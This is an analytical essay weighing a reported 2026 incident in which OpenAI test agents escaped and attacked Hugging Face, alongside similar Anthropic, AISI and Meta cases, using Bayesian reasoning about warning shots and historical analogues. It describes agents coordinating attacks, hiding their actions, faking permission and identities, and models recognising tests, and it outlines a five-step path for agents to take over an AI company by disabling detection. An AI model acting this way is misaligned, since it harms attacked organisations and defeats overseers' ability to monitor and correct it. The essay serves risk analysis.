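It was also less than a full loss of control, which requires that people cannot stop the system. OpenAI did not try to stop these agents until 19 July, because it did not know what they were doing, and it began shutting down the test runs once it looked. The July agents misbehaved, but they were not what the policy analyst Samuel Hammond calls a "rogue AI", one that has left its servers and is actively evading human control (cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*).

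### Dangerous agents, careless people or good publicity?

Some people see the incident mainly as evidence about AI. Soares called it "a warning shot to not make them smarter" in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that AI developers had expected such an incident for years and "still don't know how to prevent it". She thought it showed how little outsiders know about the way companies use unreleased models.

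Others see it mainly as evidence about OpenAI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in the same news report that OpenAI has always told "a story about how dangerous their models are", which investors hear as a story about power. He added that the abilities that let a model attack computers also help it defend them. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick accused OpenAI of hype, arguing that it had described its own control failure in a tone of awe. In her view, the models escaped "because someone left the door open". The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

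Almost any view can be made to fit an event after it happens, so it is fairer to test each view by what it would have led someone to expect in June.

| View | What it predicts | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| Training teaches agents to succeed by any means | Cheating becomes more elaborate as models improve, even when they notice that it is forbidden | Such behaviour became more common during training, and some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on |
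| Companies are careless with a manageable hazard | Trouble starts where controls are off, and normal controls would prevent most of it | The tests lacked the usual monitoring, and the normal product set-up can make attempts to break into infrastructure over 100 times rarer |
| Companies exaggerate to impress investors | The story shrinks when outsiders look into it | Outside investigators found a larger and more organised operation than the first announcement described |

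The third view held up worst. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Cotra, a METR researcher, learned that she had been wrong to assume that a few agents had escaped separately. She also learned that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts the team studied. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, and the later intrusion into the company's own systems was out of scope. But exaggeration would not have produced these findings, and a company that wanted publicity would probably not have put its largest planned training run on hold. Klonick did not claim that OpenAI had invented or staged the attack, and the findings do not affect her complaint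 about the company's tone.

The first two views both held up well, and they are compatible. Klonick wrote four weeks before the full technical account, which describes agents combining several previously unknown software flaws. The breach took too much effort for the systems to have simply been left open. However, OpenAI also reports that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident, but it supports Klonick's view that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal.

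The agents also behaved less uniformly than the first view implies. Some left the message board because they judged the attack unethical, and others objected to particular tactics. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted permission it had no right to give. Training had evidently left some limits in place, but they were not reliable.

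### Who should have changed their mind?

Some people had predicted this kind of event in writing. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Astral Codex Ten cites, argued that training agents to complete tasks would give them goals based on success at those tasks. METR's study of February and March 2026 had already found agents that cheated and erased the evidence. But some critics thought that safety researchers' experiments were too contrived to show how models would act in the real world, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*.

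The same event should have changed these two groups' estimates by very different amounts. Suppose a worried observer put the chance that powerful AI would escape control at 20%. She thought an incident like this had a 95% chance of happening by the end of 2026 if AI was going to escape control, and a 90% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so her estimate rises to 21%. A sceptic started at 2% and thought the incident had a 50% chance in the dangerous case and a 5% chance otherwise. His likelihood ratio is 10, so his estimate rises to 17%. The numbers are invented, but they show how an event can be a warning shot, in the first meaning, for one person while barely changing another person's estimate.

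Few people behaved like this. Some of those who had predicted the incident most confidently spoke of it as a turning point. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". The essay calls this puzzling, since Altman knew the arguments for expecting such an event. His reaction makes more sense under the second meaning, because someone can accept an argument for years and act on it only after seeing an example.

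The economist Tyler Cowen drew some comfort from how little damage the attack did. The same essay replies that the first light rain from a hurricane is no reassurance about the rest of the storm. That is mostly right but slightly overstated, because if a devastating first incident would have been more alarming, a mild one has to be at least a little reassuring. Suppose the first incident had a 10% chance of being severe if AI is going to escape control and a 2% chance if it isn't. A mild first incident then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.98, or 0.92, which would lower a 20% estimate that AI will escape control to 18.7%.

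### Is the world halfway to an AI takeover?

Cotra gave the most alarming interpretation of anyone who had studied the evidence directly. She wrote that, measured from the reward hacks known six months earlier, July's events felt like "more than 50% of the way" to a complete AI takeover. Most of the earlier cases involved a single agent that altered a test or read an answer file it wasn't supposed to see. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days and tried to hide what they were doing.

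She listed the ways behaviour had changed: the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition and duration of their unwanted goals, and their deceptiveness. None of these has an agreed unit or a known level at which a takeover becomes possible. The number of agents is the easiest to measure, but even there "halfway" depends on the scale. If a takeover needed a million cooperating agents, a figure chosen only for illustration, going from one agent to 1,200 would cover 0.12% of the distance if you count agents and 51% if you count tenfold increases.

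Her phrase could also refer to steps along a path. She later explained that she was thinking of agents that first take over the AI company. In outline, they would:

- set up a hidden and lasting presence inside the company,
- disable the systems meant to find them,
- bring newer models into the group,
- gain control of the company's work as people delegate more of it,
- seize wider power once governments and armed forces depend on the same systems.

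Being partway along a list is weak evidence about the chance of reaching the end. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of following the one before, the chance of completing them all would be 33%. At 20% each, it would be about 1 in 3,000. Nobody has the data on AI companies needed to estimate the real chances, so the percentage is best read as a measure of how far Cotra's expectations moved.

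That still carries some weight, since she is one of only three outsiders who examined the records at OpenAI. She also made a testable prediction that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. That would go well beyond the minimal version that METR considered plausible in its study earlier in 2026. Finding out whether she is right would be more informative than arguing about whether the world is at 40% or 60%.

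### The same failure in other laboratories

If carelessness at OpenAI were the whole explanation, other organisations should have had no such trouble. Three of them reported some within weeks.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April, and affected three organisations. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

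These incidents had a different cause from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Klonick's open-door analogy fits this case almost exactly, though it fits OpenAI's imperfectly. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own.

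The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Malicious software that it had published ran on 15 real computer systems.
- An internal research model, the newest, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

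Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. The evidence of the newest model's good behaviour comes from a single run. The Opus runs are harder to explain as a simple misunderstanding, because the model had worked out that the company it was attacking was real. In two of the four Opus runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

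The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem. It found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to try to persuade the owner of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the owner refused. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the Institute's statement that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real harm. The Institute could not tell how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

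Understanding AI reports that Meta also disclosed a similar attack by one of its models. 80,000 Hours lists two more OpenAI cases that came to light in September. Independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, and OpenAI confirmed that an attack on RubyGems, a software service, had taken place two months before the one on Hugging Face. In July, when Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the Hugging Face attack as the first publicly known case of its kind, the RubyGems attack had already happened but was not publicly known.

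These disclosures strengthen the case that the problem is not limited to one company, but they are not independent evidence. Suppose each organisation's report, taken alone, had a likelihood ratio of 3. Four independent reports would multiply the odds by 81. But the incidents came from similar hacking tests, mostly with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and Anthropic looked for its cases because OpenAI had announced one. If a shared habit of careless testing explains all four, the combined ratio might be little more than 3. Understanding AI notes that the public versions of these models would almost certainly refuse to carry out such attacks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

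### A chatbot's mistake and a Chinese ship

One of the most dangerous reported AI incidents of 2026 involved a chatbot's mistake rather than a disobedient agent. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at the special operations command for the Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to examine the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo.

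The US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after an AI-generated intelligence error, and officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*). A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war" (quoted in Ruberry, 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*).

That description comes from one anonymous source, and it leaves out several steps. American forces would have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to refuse to back down. As with the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War, nobody can know how the later steps would have gone. In one respect the episode was worse than the false alarm of November 1979, which officers caught within minutes. The false report in 2026 led to plans for an operation before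 anyone caught it.

The ship incident is almost no evidence about loss of control. People would be about as likely to rely too much on a chatbot's wrong answer whether or not future agents will pursue goals of their own, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The incident is much better evidence for another path to disaster, which more obedient models would not prevent, in which AI does what people ask but gets it wrong, and armed forces act before checking.

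### Why a rising count of incidents says little

With so many disclosures in a few months, it is tempting to conclude that AI became much more dangerous in the summer of 2026. But a count of reported incidents is the product of four things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share that somebody notices × share of those that become public

Suppose that in one year the use of AI agents doubles, the risk in each use halves, and companies go from noticing 10% of harmful events to noticing 30%. If they publish the same share of what they notice, the number of published incidents triples, even though each use is half as risky. The number could also fall while the danger grows, if other companies publish less because state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI after its disclosure.

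The dates can also mislead. The disclosures in July, August and September covered events going back to at least April. A graph of incidents by announcement date would show a sudden jump in late July, but much of that jump would be due to people starting to look for them. Toner points out that no American rule on frontier AI would have required OpenAI or Hugging Face to tell anyone.

Public databases have problems too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news articles about AI into incidents and hazards and uses AI to write the summaries. One entry, OECD's *Deployment of AI-Powered Autonomous Vessels to Track Chinese Ghost Fleets* (2026), covers unmanned boats that watch for illegal fishing and notes "no reported harm yet". Another, OECD's *US Navy's 'Project 33' Integrates AI and Robotics to Counter China* (2024), covers a military plan. Such entries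 can help someone looking for possible dangers, but a total that includes them mixes plans with accidents and will rise whenever journalists write more about AI.

Dividing incidents by the number of uses gives comparable rates only if everyone counts the same thing. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about 1 in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 are about 1 in 12, a rate nearly two thousand times higher. Anthropic counted runs in which a model broke into a real system, across a large and varied set of tests, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts, in a small set of runs that it had reason to examine closely. Neither rate is an estimate of how often an agent in ordinary use would attack somebody.

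Repeating the same measurement under fixed conditions would be more informative. After July, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into the surrounding infrastructure while working on the same cybersecurity problems. If the company ran this test on every new model with the same safeguards and published the results, wider use or more press coverage could not explain a rise. The test could still understate the danger if models learned to recognise it.

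## Does the absence of a warning mean safety?

Suppose OpenAI runs its new break-in test on its next model, and the model does nothing wrong. The result is reassuring only to the extent that a dangerous model would have failed. Likewise, a year without incidents is weak evidence of safety if nobody would have noticed or reported one.

Suppose the prior probability that AI is heading for disaster is 10%, and that 90% of safe worlds have no warning signs (the other 10% have false alarms). The effect of seeing no warning signs then depends on what share of dangerous worlds also have none.

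| Dangerous worlds with no warning | Risk after silence | Risk after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 85% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 95% | 10.5% | 5% |

If dangerous systems give no warning 20% of the time, the absence of a warning lowers the estimated risk by about three-quarters. At 85%, it lowers the estimate by almost nothing. At 95%, dangerous systems are less likely to give a warning than harmless but clumsy ones, so the absence of a warning slightly raises the estimate. By conservation of expected evidence, a warning would then have to lower it, which hardly anyone who worries about AI believes.

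Most people don't know how likely a real danger would be to give no warning. Someone who thought 20% and 85% were equally plausible values for that chance would put the risk from AI at 6.1% after a period without warnings. If AI then turned out to be dangerous, there would be an 81% chance that the danger was the kind with an 85% chance of giving no warning. A long period without warnings is therefore mainly evidence against dangers that would probably have produced one.

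### Why the worst dangers might come unannounced

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute respectively, argue that the most dangerous AI would give no warning. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from the book's online supplement, they write that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make the kind of clumsy mistake that lets people stop it. If it wanted something people would oppose, an early attempt would only get it retrained or switched off, so it would do better to wait until it could win.

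On this view, any disaster that people survive will come from a much weaker system, and the survivors may draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist made a biological weapon with an AI's help, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Smaller harms also might not increase steadily up to the largest one. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

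*A Closer Look at Before and After* also questions whether people can learn much about strong systems by testing weak ones. It compares this to choosing a dictator. To find out whether your colleague Bob would abuse power, you could make him the mock dictator of your town. But the townspeople could still beat him up or refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour would be a poor guide to what he would do with an army.

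Bob may sincerely intend to govern well and change his mind only when he commands the army. Similarly, an AI could honestly pass every test because none gave it a real chance to take power. Researchers could try to trick a weak model into believing it had that chance, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model researchers can fool differs from one that sees real options. A good enough theory of how AI systems think could connect the two cases, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe nobody has one.

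Without such a theory, people may also fail to recognise a warning when they get one. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another part of the supplement, gives the example of the Titan, a submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic. Its owner, OceanGate, relied on sensors to detect damage to the carbon-fibre hull. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The next few deep dives went well, but in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone on board.

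OceanGate's director of marine operations warned in 2018 that repeated dives could damage the hull, and that the hull could fail within milliseconds, too fast for monitoring to help. The company fired him. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in a worse position than OceanGate was, because no expert understands AI systems as well as engineers understand hulls.

### Why clumsy early attempts are likely

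Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the idea of a sharp line between AI systems too weak to kill everyone and systems strong enough to do it. They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the argument. They expect AI to pass gradually through a wide middle range, and compare it to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not take over the world. An AI in that range would successfully resist control in some situations and fail to in others, and people could correct the problems they saw. They say OpenAI made its models much more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

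Other writers have given reasons to expect visible failures along the way. Companies retrain and replace their models often, so a model that expected to lose its goals in the next update might act even if it was unlikely to succeed. Models are also much better at some things than at others, so a model could easily overestimate its chances or miss an obstacle it didn't understand. But a model might still wait if it was confident of passing its goals on to its successors.

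*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a forum post, also doubts that there is a single threshold. A reply to it argues that gradual progress does not solve the basic problem, because at some point people still have to apply what they learned from survivable failures to a system whose failure they would not survive.

Gradual progress should make this easier, because each new model differs less from the last one that people understood. It also gives developers many chances to catch impatient or overconfident models. But developers train away the misbehaviour they catch, which could leave them with models that are safe or models that are more patient. If early attempts were common for some years and then stopped, either explanation would fit.

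### What the incidents of 2026 settle

The incidents of 2026 showed that AI can give signs of trouble before it is able to take over the world. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests and attacked Hugging Face were nowhere near that capable. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a forum reply to Barnett and colleagues, suggests that AI systems may not try to escape or take over unless they know they can succeed. The agents at OpenAI did try something very ambitious, but they were pursuing a test score rather than power, so the suggestion could still be right about takeovers.

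The incidents are much weaker evidence about which of the two sides is right. Barnett and colleagues expected visible trouble from systems in the middle range, and Yudkowsky and Soares expected any clear disaster to come from systems well short of superintelligence. The Hugging Face attack fits both expectations, so the likelihood ratio between the two views is close to 1.

Each side also made a claim that now looks weaker. Barnett and colleagues were confident that people would notice problems and correct them, but OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble from May and kept the tests running. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that it would not be news when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, but the Hugging Face attack made news around the world.

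### The claim that there is no fire alarm

Yudkowsky's separate claim, in a 2017 essay, was that there would be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do more or less anything a person can. He accepted that there might be signs, but thought that none of them would make it socially acceptable to be alarmed.

The argument starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. According to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, some alone and some with two others. After a few minutes, white smoke began to come through a vent in the wall and thickened until it filled the room. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror.

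Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When the other two people in the room were actors who ignored it, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. If each member of a group had been as likely to act as someone alone, one group in 64 would have failed to report the smoke.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless. Each person tries to seem calm while checking how the others react, and the others seem calm for the same reason. A fire alarm gets people to leave even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door. Once it rings, everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

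Eight groups is a small sample, and people don't always freeze. The podcast Skeptoid cites a later study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. Somebody intervened about 90% of the time, and was more likely to when more people were present. A fight is much easier to recognise than smoke of unknown origin, so both results may be right. Yudkowsky's claim is about ambiguous signs, which are more like the smoke.

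He expected signs of AGI to stay ambiguous. When a computer beats the world champion at chess or Go, one person concludes that AI has improved and another that the game was easier than it looked. He also thought that most confident forecasts weren't based on a real model. In one survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but the answer rose to 121 years when the question was about every occupation.

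At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel had not thought through its claim that AGI was far away.

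Mowshowitz, responding to the essay, agreed that there would be no fire alarm but thought it was unfair to the panel. He considered stopping to think a good response to a hard question. In his view, the researchers would have had to search through a huge number of unimpressive tasks and guess what "very confident" meant to answer well. They also risked being laughed at if somebody accomplished the task they named, especially with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, in the room.

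Mowshowitz accepted that experts have reasons to sound calm. A researcher who says AGI is near looks foolish if it doesn't arrive and gains little if it does. Experts would therefore often sound calm whether or not AGI was near, so their public calm is weak evidence that it is far away.

Early false alarms can make later warnings harder to raise. In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for saying that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. They think people were right to dismiss his claim about that chatbot, but that it then became harder to raise the question about later ones. A false alarm is a good reason to trust a sign less only if the thing it warns about has stayed the same.

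People still disagree about the signs in 2026. Several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. A day later, the computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligent AI.

It has become easier to express alarm, though, which counts against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted so much attention in September. Coxon had warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", but others had said this before him with much less effect. Alarm can evidently become more socially acceptable without a decisive new sign.

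People could also try to agree in advance on what would count as an alarm. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose in *Artificial Canaries* that experts map how AI milestones depend on one another, and that the map be used to choose early warning signs. An expert who had already agreed that a milestone mattered would find it harder to explain away.

### Models that recognise a test

The comparison METR published suggests that models are getting better at recognising tests, which is one reason a danger might stay hidden. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in a footnote that a model that knows it is being tested could stop misbehaving where people can see it but keep the underlying tendency.

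Running more tests may not help. Suppose a dangerous model recognises a test 75% of the time and then behaves perfectly, but misbehaves 80% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test. One test would catch it 20% of the time. If it recognises each test independently of the others, ten tests would miss it only 11% of the time. But if the tests are so alike that it recognises either all ten or none, they would miss it 75% of the time. With the other numbers from the example at the start, ten clean results would cut a 10% risk to 1.3% if the tests are independent, but only to 8.5% if they are that alike.

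Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that a real system was part of a simulation and kept attacking it. A model might break into a computer during a test because it thinks the exercise calls for it, but refuse to do so outside the test. Test awareness can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed dangers, depending on what the model thinks the testers want.

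Researchers can look for signs of this in the reasoning models write out before they act, but that may be getting harder. *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* (Lovely, 2026) says that OpenAI reportedly made its Astra model more capable in a way that also made it harder to understand. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, said this might be the single worst development for AI safety so far.

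### Companies that disclose late or not at all

Members of the public learn of a warning sign only if a company notices it and tells them. Suppose 80% of dangerous worlds and 10% of safe ones produce a sign, companies notice half of the signs, and they publish half of those they notice. A member of the public would then see no sign in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 97.5% of the safe ones. If the initial probability of danger were 10%, seeing no sign would lower it to 2.4% for someone who could see every sign, but only to 8.4% for a member of the public.

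In mid-June 2026, there was no public record of AI agents breaking out of OpenAI's tests, although one had reached the internet in May. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, complain that OpenAI didn't admit to the break-outs until late July, and that the public didn't learn how bad they were until August.

Another warning took longer to become public. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report from late September. It said that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time.

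Even an outside investigation may leave gaps in the evidence. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) list what OpenAI withheld from the investigators, Wijk and colleagues. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that the investigators could not use. The investigators also had too many records to read in six days, so they relied heavily on another OpenAI model, Sol, which had taken part in the activity. Greenblatt said that their understanding of what the agents were trying to do changed greatly near the end of the investigation, when they received much fuller data. Lovely notes that OpenAI has not explained what it meant when it reported that agents had later taken control of a whole cluster of its research servers.

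Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment of its research because it thought the details could help other developers speed up. But the absence of a warning is less reassuring when a company can decide what outsiders see, whatever its motive.

### When warnings and silence both count as support

The argument that danger may come without warning is easy to abuse. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of treating misbehaviour by AI models as support for their theory while dismissing good behaviour as an act. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

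Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial defence for discounting a model's friendly behaviour as evidence of safety. Companies train their models to be friendly, so friendly behaviour is likely whatever goals a model has, and each instance should lower an estimate of the risk only slightly. But small reductions can add up. Suppose a safe model would be friendly in 99% of situations and a dangerous one in 95%. Friendly behaviour in one situation would barely change a 10% risk that the model is dangerous, but friendly behaviour in twenty independent situations would cut it to 4.6%. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the same training influences behaviour in all twenty situations, so they aren't independent.

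Barnett and colleagues' own theory has a similar weakness. They argue that the bad behaviour of current models, such as blackmail and cheating, shows human rather than alien motives. But people have misbehaved in so many ways that it is hard to think of misbehaviour this theory would rule out.

Both sides could make testable predictions. If models are learning to hide misbehaviour, it should fall faster in obvious tests than in realistic situations with no sign of monitoring. If training is making models safer, misbehaviour should fall in both.

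Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the attack "exactly what has been predicted". How much the attack supports a prediction depends on whether the people who made it would have lowered their estimates after a summer with no such attack. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that it was hard to say whether any event would raise much more alarm about AI. A quiet summer would not have proved them wrong, so the attack gives them little support.

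## How much can historical analogues tell us?

No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so people who want to know what AI will do often reason from historical analogues, which are past events or processes that share some features with it. Those who think AI is dangerous may cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which a small army overthrew an empire, while those who think it is manageable may cite electricity, which took decades to change how people work. Both comparisons can be historically accurate, so accuracy alone cannot show which deserves more weight.

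### What makes an analogy a good argument

An argument from analogy has a source, which people know about, and a target, which they want to know about. The two are alike in some ways, the source has a further feature, and so the target may have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1785, when the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that these planets might also support life.

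Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy, because most similarities are irrelevant. A closer resemblance can even make the argument weaker. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that there might be simple life on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today, but it was more likely to have life then because cold makes life harder.

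The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good analogy in science. The source and target must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the outcome in the source, and the target must not lack anything essential to that connection. Reid's argument is weak on the second condition, because he had no evidence that orbits and moons make a planet habitable.

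Paul Bartha considers Hesse's conditions too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning as they attract electricity. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to metal points. Bartha requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the outcome, but a strong correlation can be enough. He also requires that no critical difference break that connection in the target. Even when an analogy meets both conditions, he thinks it usually shows only that an idea deserves investigation, not how probable it is.

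### Possibility, frequency and mechanism

How good an analogue has to be depends on what it is used to show. One case is enough to show that something is possible. A single conquest, however unusual, refutes the claim that no small force can overthrow a state thousands of times its size.

To estimate how often something happens, you need many cases, including the failures, and a rule for choosing them that does not depend on how they turned out. Famous examples are a poor sample because people remember them for their outcomes.

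An analogue can also reveal a mechanism. In one nuclear close call, for example, a sabotage alarm nearly sent armed fighters into the air. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new drug, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might relieve pain like morphine, and later tests on animals and people proved him right. The curled tails were useful as evidence of a shared effect on the body, but he could not have used them to estimate what fraction of new drugs relieve pain.

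### Discounting for doubt about relevance

People are rarely sure that an analogue shares the mechanism that matters. Suppose it would have a likelihood ratio of R if it did, and you give that a probability of s. If it does not, it tells you nothing, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratio to use is the average of the two:

s × R + (1 − s)

If R is 9 and s is 0.25, this is 2.25 + 0.75, or 3. A 5% estimate of some danger would then rise to 14%, compared with 32% if the analogue were fully relevant.

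Suppose a relevant analogue had a 90% chance of turning out as it did if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. The formula's ratio of 3 assumes that an irrelevant analogue also had a 10% chance of turning out that way. If such outcomes are common for other reasons, and that chance was 50%, the ratio falls to 1.5. Wars and conquests are common in history, so people should be wary of treating any one of them as rare and informative.

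### Can a tank of fluid confirm a claim about black holes?

Philosophers of physics have argued about the relevance of analogues in a case where the analogy is unusually exact. In the 1970s, Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off a faint glow of heat, much too weak to detect against the background radiation of space. In 1981, William Unruh suggested studying "dumb holes", in which a fluid flows faster than sound can travel through it, so no sound can escape. The equations for sound in such a fluid have the same form as Hawking's equations for light near a black hole. In 2016, Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting the sound version of Hawking's radiation in an ultracold gas.

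*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) argues that analogue experiments can be evidence about real black holes if the models of the two systems share an assumption as well as matching equations. In this case, the shared assumption is that physics at extremely short wavelengths, which neither model describes properly, does not disturb the radiation. A successful experiment makes this assumption more probable, and therefore Hawking's prediction too. If nothing connects the two systems, the experiment does not change the probability of the prediction.

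They also showed that extra experiments add less and less. Suppose the shared assumption is 60% probable, and black holes radiate with a probability of 80% if it is true and 30% if it is false. Before any experiments, the probability that black holes radiate is then 60%. If each successful experiment makes the odds on the assumption four times as high, the first raises this probability to 73% and the second to 78%. No number of experiments can raise it above 80%, because the experiments test fluids and the remaining doubt is about black holes.

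Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018) replied in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* that the argument begs the question. Physicists wanted to find out whether the theory describes real black holes, and an experiment on a fluid cannot establish that. It can show only that anything the theory describes will radiate.

Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, take a middle view. They compare the experiments to drug tests on mice, which provide some evidence about people but don't prove that the drug will work on them. They also point out that the theoretical case for the shared assumption depends on conditions that nobody has checked for black holes. The dispute was still open when *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) argued that inferences from analogues of the expanding universe are better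 supported, because the theory linking these analogues to their target is already well tested.

The middle view seems the most reasonable. Crowther and colleagues are right that the experiment cannot establish its own relevance, but doubt about s does not make it zero. Historical analogues for AI are weaker evidence than dumb holes. They have no matching equations, nobody can rerun them, and several may depend on the same doubtful assumption, in which case citing more of them soon stops helping.

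### Two warnings before COVID-19

Earlier coronaviruses show how informative a good analogue can be. SARS appeared in southern China in late 2002, infected more than 8,000 people in about 30 countries and territories, and killed nearly 800. MERS, identified in 2012, spreads to people from camels and has killed about a third of its known patients. Neither caused a pandemic, but the virus behind COVID-19, which emerged in late 2019, is a close relative of the SARS virus.

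By 2013, coronaviruses had twice passed from animals to people, spread between them and killed many of those they infected. The next virus would work in much the same way, so s was close to 1.

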